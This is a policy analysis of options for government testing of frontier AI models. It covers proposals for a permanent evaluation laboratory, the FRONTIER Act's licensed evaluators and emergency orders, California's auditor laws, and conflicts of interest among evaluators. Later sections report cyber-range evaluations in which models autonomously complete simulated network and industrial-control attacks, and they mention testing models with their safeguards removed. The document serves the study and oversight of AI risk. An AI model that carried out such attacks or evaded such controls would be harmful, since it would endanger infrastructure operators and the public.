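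The Federation prefers this form because such a centre can recruit outside civil service hiring rules and offer researchers more freedom to publish than they have in industry. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory, and CAISI would oversee it. However, setting one up takes about 18 months, and the department would have to show that existing organisations don't meet its needs and that it has the expertise to judge the new laboratory's work. The government therefore can't use the National AI Laboratory as a substitute for a competent CAISI.

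Research centres of this kind also have a mixed record. The Federation acknowledges complaints that the Department of Energy micromanaged its centres, that agencies renewed contracts without seriously considering alternatives, and that some centres gradually moved beyond their original missions. To limit these risks, Commerce could begin with a prototype employing a few dozen people.

A bigger concern is the laboratory's mission, which includes both promoting American AI exports and finding security problems in American models. This gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient with the products it is helping to sell. The United States made the same mistake with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the promotion was weakening the regulation.

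Using existing research centres instead could save much of the 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a plan for the Defense Department to designate some of them as assessors of frontier AI, with candidates including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. But according to the proposal for a National AI Laboratory, centres like the Software Engineering Institute concentrate on defence and don't do the comprehensive evaluations that NIST needs.

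The Institute for Progress wants Congress to fund the duties that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 already recommends for CAISI, at an estimated $84 million a year, rather than create a new institution. The goal, which it calls "readiness", is for the government to continuously anticipate new capabilities, prepare for them and respond. CAISI would concentrate on national security and leave industry to run most general capability tests. Other agencies with the right expertise would help to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is the easiest plan to start, because CAISI already does a small amount of most of this work, but it gives CAISI no guaranteed way to make anyone heed its findings.

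Scale AI calls for a "standing, independent evaluation capability", but much of it would be private. Companies and other outside evaluators would be the "backbone" and would build and run the tests. Government agencies would choose the dangers to test for, interpret the results and pass them on, while developers would provide access. Scale says this needs no new law or agency.

Scale has a commercial interest in this plan because it sells AI testing to governments and companies. It already works with CAISI under a joint research agreement, and Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that it could build tests like DualChem "over and over again" in other fields. That doesn't make the plan wrong, and Scale is right that evaluators shouldn't wait for a crisis before building tests. But if officials only commission tests and read the results, they may not notice when a test is badly designed.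 The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls the Defense Department's own testing work with Scale promising but recommends that the department move beyond vendor-led tests and lead its own.

| Proposal | Legal form | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | Larger centre within NIST | Mainly government staff | Direct warnings to the president |
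| National AI Laboratory | Contractor-run research centre under the Commerce Department | The centre's own researchers | Flexible hiring and long-term research |
| Readiness mission | Existing CAISI with more money | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Continuous monitoring of all important models |
| Scale AI's framework | Agreements and commissions under existing law | Outside evaluators such as Scale | Private firms supply most of the technical capacity |

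CAISI+ seems the best fit for a government that wants independent judgement, and the Institute for Progress's plan is the most practical way to begin. With either, the government could still buy individual tests from Scale or anyone else.

### Would a funded laboratory be better than pre-approval?

Some supporters of a stronger CAISI want it partly because they don't want a mandatory review. Castro takes this position in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He accepts that models like Mythos create real cyber risks, but he thinks Congress should respond by giving CAISI more money to evaluate them and develop specific safeguards, while the country improves its generally poor cybersecurity.

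Castro compares models to software and publications, which Americans can normally release without official permission. He thinks requiring approval would slow companies that update their products every few months and do little about foreign models that anyone can download. He also expects politics to influence approvals, and asks readers to imagine Anthropic's existing dispute with the Department of War if officials could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

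Cooperation is the main advantage of his alternative. Developers have generally been willing to give CAISI access, and a company has less reason to hide a problem from testers who can't block its product. Some developers will disclose less if an honest disclosure could cost them two months of sales, so this argument seems right, though incomplete.

The obvious objection, in line with Gottheimer's case for a mandatory review, is that testing alone can't prevent a release. If a laboratory finds that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, the developer can still release it. According to Transformer's reporting, other officials can ignore the laboratory too. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over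 instead.

This episode is awkward for both sides. It shows that good testing doesn't ensure good decisions, which is a problem for Castro's argument. The political interference he feared also happened without a pre-approval law, so avoiding such a law is not enough to prevent it. A law with clear criteria might leave officials less room to improvise. But the government was able to stop a model without one.

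Advisory testing can have influence if people trust it. UK AISI has no power over releases either, but Transformer reports that it feeds its findings into regulation and works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In car safety, the Associated Press describes how the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards, but doesn't approve each new model before sale. Buyers can compare the crash ratings, which gives manufacturers a reason to improve them. But the agency can also order recalls, and CAISI, unlike the agency, has stopped publishing its reports.

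Castro is probably right that better testing should come before a broad system of approvals, since an approval means little if the test behind it is poor. He is less convincing when he treats funding for testing as an alternative to any power to block models. For the small number of models that could help kill many people, a government that has paid for a good test will want the power to act on the result.

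### Harms that laboratory tests miss

In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, the research institute Data & Society welcomed government oversight but objected that, to be effective, it can't be "only a single point of intervention, in a lab environment". The institute also wants audits, assessments of a system's wider effects, and basic protections for data and privacy. It cites a CAISI report that calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice".

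Many harms depend on how people use a model. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A test of dangerous chemistry or hacking would not have found this, and testers can't think of every mistake an agent might make once it can message strangers. A model might also do well on a test of medical questions but badly in a hospital where records are incomplete and staff have no time to check its answers.

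The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) explains that models often perform less reliably in real conditions than in tests, because results depend on the data, the surroundings and how an organisation uses the model. Laboratory scores can therefore exaggerate or miss a danger. A model that breaks into a simple simulated network might fail against a real one with alert defenders, while one that fails the test might succeed in the hands of attackers who are more patient than the testers.

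Supporters of a permanent laboratory can reply that much of this objection applies to a single test before release. A laboratory can keep testing a model while people use it and change its tests as reports come in. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, with help from the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, to study how organisations build models into real systems and what new risks emerge. The information-sharing centre would also give testers evidence about real attacks.

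That is a good answer for hacking and weapons, but a weak one for the harms that most concern Data & Society. Reports from banks and power companies won't show whether an employer's hiring software treats applicants unfairly. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI now concentrates on such questions. Agencies that already enforce employment, consumer and health law are better placed to answer them, because they can investigate employers and hospitals as well as model developers. A testing laboratory could lend those agencies technical staff, but governments shouldn't expect it to replace them.

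Data & Society also objected that a proposed White House working group would reportedly include only government and industry. It wanted independent researchers, labour representatives and affected communities to take part. More testing won't solve this problem, because if only officials and developers choose the tests, they may keep measuring the dangers they already worry about.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

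Governments already watch some dangerous or important businesses continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants to observe the control room and check maintenance. It expanded this programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year. An examiner who knows a bank well can notice when it starts taking unfamiliar risks, which a one-time visitor might miss.

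The comparison supports continuous oversight, but these inspectors check a company's behaviour against detailed rules rather than testing a product. Their equivalent in AI would check how a developer protects its models from theft, or how it uses them internally before release. A laboratory that only receives a model over the internet wouldn't see either. Frontier models also have no detailed operating licence, so a resident inspector would have much less to check against.

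Inspectors can miss a problem even when they are stationed on site. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant while the damage grew. It had also let the owner delay a shutdown for inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general later concluded that a wish to reduce the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

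Bank supervision has similar problems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong. He reported in 2009 that supervisors often deferred to the banks and that some staff worried about "regulatory capture", in which officials come to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. Supervisors can also find the right problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had both access and legal power, which suggests that continuous testing backed by legal power may not be enough for AI either.

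The risk of capture may be greater for an AI laboratory than for nuclear or bank regulators. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have a legal right to enter the companies they oversee. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, so a tester who is too critical could make a developer less willing to share its next model. Some testers will also have worked for a developer or hope to work for one later. A ban on hiring such people would exclude many of those who understand the models best.

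One common safeguard is to rotate inspectors. The NRC generally limits a resident inspector's time at one plant to seven years. Frequent moves lose some of the knowledge that justified a permanent inspector. A central AI laboratory could largely avoid this loss by moving testers from one developer's models to another's, since much of what they learn about a Google model will also help them test one from OpenAI. But the laboratory as a whole would still need the developers' goodwill, unless it had a legal right to test their models.

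## The case for evaluators outside government

A permanent laboratory inside government needs the developers' goodwill, expert staff who could earn more elsewhere, and politicians who don't interfere with its findings. Some people therefore want private companies and nonprofits to do most of the testing. The government would set the standard, license the evaluators and keep the power to act in an emergency.

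The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports this approach, argues that specialists in the AI industry have expertise, greater capacity and competitive incentives. A private evaluator can also hire without going through the civil service. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the licensing model, adds that the technology changes faster than any law. Congress would struggle to keep a list of required tests up to date, but competing evaluators can change their methods whenever they like, and the government can revoke the licence of any evaluator whose methods don't work.

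Supporters also hope to keep testing at a distance from politicians by giving it to a private nonprofit, whose staff a president can't dismiss. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical judges. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. CAISI has even less protection than those agencies because it belongs to a department run by a cabinet member.

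### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main bill for this approach, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The bill divides these developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

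| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough |

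A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant would have to explain which tests it plans to use, how it will keep them current and who will carry them out. To grant a licence, the under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

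A developer that hires an IVO must give it timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers both released models and those the company uses only internally. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer little chance to negotiate the wording beforehand. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must send a further report within seven days. This arrangement is more like a permanent laboratory than a one-time review.

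Under the IVO's unusual standard, a developer passes if its safety measures ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident above the casualty or damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

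Suppose an IVO thinks a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily bring more than that in benefits. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model might not pass. A score on a test like DualChem can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, so two competent IVOs could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

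If an IVO decides a model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. (Developers have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters.) The word "imminent" may be less of an obstacle in the FRONTIER Act than in Anthropic's draft bill, because the Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On one reading, the risk has to exist now but the attack doesn't have to be close, though a court might read the definition more narrowly.

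The secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. If the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, it takes effect immediately and lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, unless a final order replaces it. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, where the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

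Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary issue an order before going to a judge. No court can review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims. A developer could lose six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the facts. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

In return, developers would get some protection from improvised decisions. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration that wanted to repeat the Fable 5 suspension would have to follow it or justify the suspension on different grounds.

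The bill gives the government much less power over a model whose danger is not imminent. It allows fines for denying access or failing to respond to a report, but not for a response that the IVO considers inadequate. A developer could publish the IVO's criticism and release the model anyway. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have ways to make companies close such gaps early. The under secretary can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even though developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

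*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, suggests another weakness in the office that would run the scheme. The bill creates the under secretary's post in a one-sentence definition and gives its holder 180 days to write three sets of regulations. The only funding it authorises is fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Very large developers then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so the first assessments might not begin until a year and a half after the bill became law.

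The bill may not become law soon. In September, Obernolte said he hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Keith expects Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, to take over the committee in January (*Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). If the current Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trahan's sponsorship should help with that.

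### California's two laws

California has begun to set up a system of private evaluators. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which covers verification organizations, and AB 1405, which covers a register of auditors.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can gain or lose IVO status. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, but it gives them a small incentive to do so, because a developer sued over harm from its AI system can cite an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

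According to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers, and members of the public can report misconduct by them. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

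*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, fairly calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework", but the framework will have little effect on frontier developers unless California also requires them to use it. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

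The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from taking that next step. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to be transparent about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets of this ban. The Act would probably block a state law that forced developers to admit evaluators, but SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive because they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire them.

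### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

The companies have meanwhile promised to admit evaluators voluntarily. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding third-party evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

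An embedded evaluator could learn things that a government tester with remote access to a finished model would miss. They could try early versions of the model, see how the company uses its models internally, and ask a safety researcher why a planned test never took place. But someone who spends every day with a company's staff may come to see things their way, as some of the New York Fed's bank supervisors did.

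Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

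Such promises are weak because a company can abandon them when they become expensive. An evaluator who finds a serious problem a week before a major launch has no legal right to continue the evaluation. Defenders can reply that voluntary schemes start sooner than laws. The signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026, while California's rules for IVOs aren't due until 2028. A company that dismisses its evaluator would also attract suspicion, but only if outsiders find out. The pledges would be worth more if the companies published their contracts with the evaluators, including the terms on what evaluators may see and say publicly.

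### Who pays the evaluator

The most serious objection to private evaluators is that the companies they assess pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the auditor register, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Siegel Singh, who compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

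A ban on paying for a particular result, like the one in SB 813, only partly solves this problem. An evaluator with three large clients can't easily afford to lose one, even if each contract is fair. Competition could make the pressure worse, because a developer with ten IVOs to choose from can more easily replace a strict one, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't forbid. Fathom expects licensed evaluators to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This protection has a practical purpose, since few insurers would cover an evaluator against a billion-dollar disaster, but it means the main penalty for careless work is the possible loss of a licence.

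The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would set minimum standards and accredit auditors who met them. Developers would pay fees, which the clearinghouse would use to support auditors. It would also decide which auditors examined each company. An auditor who wrote a harsh report would then depend on the clearinghouse, not the company, for its next job. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooling money to pay evaluators.

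The proposal is modeled on financial auditing, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the auditors of public companies. It is stricter in one respect, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. But the industry fee is opt-in, so a developer that expects a bad report has a good reason not to join. Congress could solve this by making the clearinghouse compulsory for the very large developers in the FRONTIER Act, which would have to hire an IVO anyway.

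In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked for less in a joint letter. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose conflicts of interest. They also suggest that companies admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as the companies' own safety employees. Admitting several groups would help even without a clearinghouse, because a company that excluded its harshest critic would still be evaluated by the others.

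Some people worry that making audits compulsory would lower their quality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that companies will run tests for show to reassure the public, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both problems are real, but a law can reduce them by requiring access and publication while letting evaluators choose the tests. The FRONTIER Act mostly takes this approach.

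### What the government would still have to do

Even supporters of private evaluation want the government to keep some role. The Foundation for American Innovation would have the Commerce Department set the criteria for licences and intervene when a catastrophe is imminent. Sexton also wants the intelligence agencies to help any licensed auditors.

The case for government testing is clearest when the tests use classified knowledge. Someone who doesn't know which details of a weapon's design are secret can't easily judge whether a model has revealed one. The government could give some private evaluators security clearances, as it does for employees of defence contractors, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for this. Even if an evaluator has a clearance, the agency that holds the information must still decide to share it, and may reasonably refuse if the evaluator's other clients are AI companies.

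The government also needs its own experts to respond to what private evaluators find. When a 72-hour referral arrives, the Commerce Secretary has to decide quickly whether to shut down a product that millions of people may use. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, it must apply them before the secretary makes the finding required for a final order. Officials who have never tested a model would struggle to tell a real emergency from an IVO's mistake.

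The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to accept this. Their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and had it evaluate AI systems itself (FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). In June, the House Science Committee approved a separate bill from Obernolte that would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

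Private evaluators also need a client. The developer of a foreign open-weight model like GLM-5.2 may never hire an evaluator, so if the government wants to know what such a model can do, it will have to run the tests or pay for them.

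## Testing models against critical systems

One argument for a permanent government laboratory is that few private evaluators own infrastructure such as power stations. A capable hacking model could do the most damage to electricity, water, banking and government networks, and nobody wants to test one on the live systems. Whether this argument works depends on the kind of test, since some tests need real machinery and others need only a list of questions.

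### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it takes to build | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question set or short exercise | Experts' time | The model has a particular piece of knowledge or skill |
| Cyber range | Months of design, or a rental fee | The model can link many steps into an attack on a simulated network |
| Copy of industrial equipment | Real machinery, a site and specialist engineers | An attack would have a physical effect |
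| Supervised search of a working system | Staff time and the owner's permission | The system has a flaw that someone can fix |

Question sets cost little more than the time of the people who write and check them. If each of DualChem's 600 questions took four hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the set would cost $240,000. For hacking, UK AISI uses short exercises that each test a few skills, such as finding the weakness in one program. A university or contractor could build these exercises too, so they don't require a permanent government facility.

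However, we can learn little about how a model would perform in a whole attack from short exercises. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Mythos solved the six longest exercises in the set every time, although each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. But it often failed in longer simulated attacks, where it had to link many steps.

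Those longer attacks take place on cyber ranges, which are harder to build. UK AISI's most difficult range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If five engineers who each cost $200,000 a year did this work, it would cost about $420,000. A run on the range costs far less, with a median of $168 for the newest model, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

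A government without a laboratory could rent a range. SpecterOps, which helped build UK AISI's ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios in *Cyber Ranges for AI* and offers to host them. AWS's *Cyber Fortress 2025* describes an exercise in which the Virginia Army National Guard defended an electric grid on a range hosted on Amazon's cloud. Both accounts come from vendors, but they suggest that a review team wouldn't have to start from scratch. The drawback is that a developer may have trained its model on the same range.

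Copies of industrial equipment are much harder to rent. A simulated pump can fail only in ways its programmers thought of, so testers have to send a command to a real machine to learn whether it would wreck the machine. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory did this in 2007, when they destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator with commands sent over a network. A site for such tests needs space, heavy equipment and people who understand both the machinery and its software. This is almost certainly the most expensive of the four kinds of test, and nobody could build such a site from scratch for a 30-day review.

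Finally, testers can search a working system for flaws, with people watching. UK AISI did something close to this on a staging version of its own research platform, a copy where engineers try out changes before they go live. In two weeks, its staff and a range of frontier models found several real problems, including an error in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff then fixed the problems. Searching the software that much of the world relies on costs far more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of Anthropic's effort to do so at over $100 million.

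### "The Last Ones" and Cooling Tower

The best-documented range is "The Last Ones", the simulated company network where UK AISI tested Mythos on a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones so testers can measure partial progress. A model may use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text it reads and writes) on each attempt.

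Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect better results.

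In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved at another point in its training, finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much of the rise from three to six was luck.

UK AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to power and water. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and turbines. The April version of Mythos got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack the machinery. The May version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

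This is worrying evidence that a frontier model can carry an attack all the way to industrial controls, but not that it could cause a blackout or poison a reservoir. Real plants often have mechanical safety devices, such as relief valves, that work without a computer, and staff who can switch to manual control.

### What ranges leave out

Neither range had anyone defending it, and UK AISI didn't penalise models for setting off alarms that would prompt an investigation at a well-guarded company.

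In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attackers succeeded significantly less often when AI agents defended the network. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* found that models could complete parts of realistic attacks but left warning signs when they had to get past defences. A permanent laboratory could make its tests more realistic by hiring people to play the defenders, but the tests would be slower and harder to compare because a human team responds differently each time.

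UK AISI took a step in this direction with Zero Energy. The cyber range has separate networks for office work, administration and research, and automatic protection on individual computers. It has no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two models solved the simulation the first time UK AISI used it. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run took about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

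These results are impressive, but Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no security team. UK AISI had switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent patches. An error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

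Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The danger is therefore greatest for organisations with poor security and nobody monitoring their networks, which probably include some water companies and local governments.

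Another test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict UK AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in many targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. The two testers may have given the model different starting positions or budgets, or they may mean different things by "hardened". The word matters because OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A permanent laboratory could publish a list of the protections a target must have to count as hardened, and use that list when testing every developer's models.

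A range can also stay useful after a model has solved it. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, because they lag the best models by four to six months. If UK AISI runs each new open-weight model on Zero Energy, it can see when one catches up and warn people.

### Which systems need a permanent site

Banks and government departments mostly run on ordinary computers and commercial software. Rented ranges and supervised searches can cover much of that, so a one-time review could include useful tests for these institutions if the team had prepared in advance.

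Power and water systems are different because testing models against them requires someone to keep and maintain a collection of old equipment. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's warning that the energy sector still has many old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet. Some are difficult to patch or can't run modern security software. A test range full of new Windows computers is a poor substitute for a 25-year-old pump controller. Searching a live plant for vulnerabilities is risky because even a routine scan can crash some old controllers.

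The United States already has facilities that could test models against critical systems. Besides Idaho's facilities and the STAISYS project at Sandia, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a testbed called Mjölnir, which the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced in April. But Mjölnir evaluates AI models that help people plan and manage the energy system. It mainly tests whether a utility can safely rely on a model, not whether an attacker could use one to shut the utility down.

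To test whether a model could help someone attack critical systems, the national laboratories would need access to unreleased models with their safeguards turned off. The government therefore probably needs an agreement between developers, CAISI and the laboratories more than it needs a new building. A permanent testing body could negotiate this agreement once and use it for every model. If a review team began negotiating only when a developer submitted a model, it might not reach an agreement before its 30-day review ended.

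### From a finding to a repair

A successful attack on a range doesn't always reveal a flaw that someone can fix. In "The Last Ones", the model exploits weaknesses the testers planted, so the result is only a general warning.

The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created is meant to handle unknown flaws in real software, which the maker can patch. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War in charge. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* and statements by CISA suggest that a report passes through these steps:

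1. A company or agency submits a flaw, and an AI system helps sort the incoming reports.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone else has already reported it.
3. It tells the software's maker through CISA's disclosure platform. CISA began managing an upgraded version itself in September, with more automation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*.
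4. The maker writes a patch, and each bank, hospital or water company that uses the software installs it.

The first difficulty is the volume of cases. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's vulnerability work, said in October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. An industry forecast for all of 2026 is about 66,000 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Many of Gold Eagle's cases may be duplicates or harmless, but a person or a reliable program has to determine which ones are.

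Installing patches is slower still. GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32, and had fully fixed only 26% of them. The NCSC advises patching within hours. If testers found a flaw on the first day of a 30-day review and the maker had a patch ready that evening, many organisations would still be exposed when the review ended.

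SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order them, so it can't force anyone to move faster. CISA's binding directives under the executive order cover the computers of civilian federal agencies, not those of a rural water company, which can ignore Gold Eagle's advice.

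In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts call the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown but think it could help organisations decide what to fix first. That may be its most valuable use. Gazlay says that most vulnerabilities don't need a patch and that he needs "to see proof" before he tells anyone to act.

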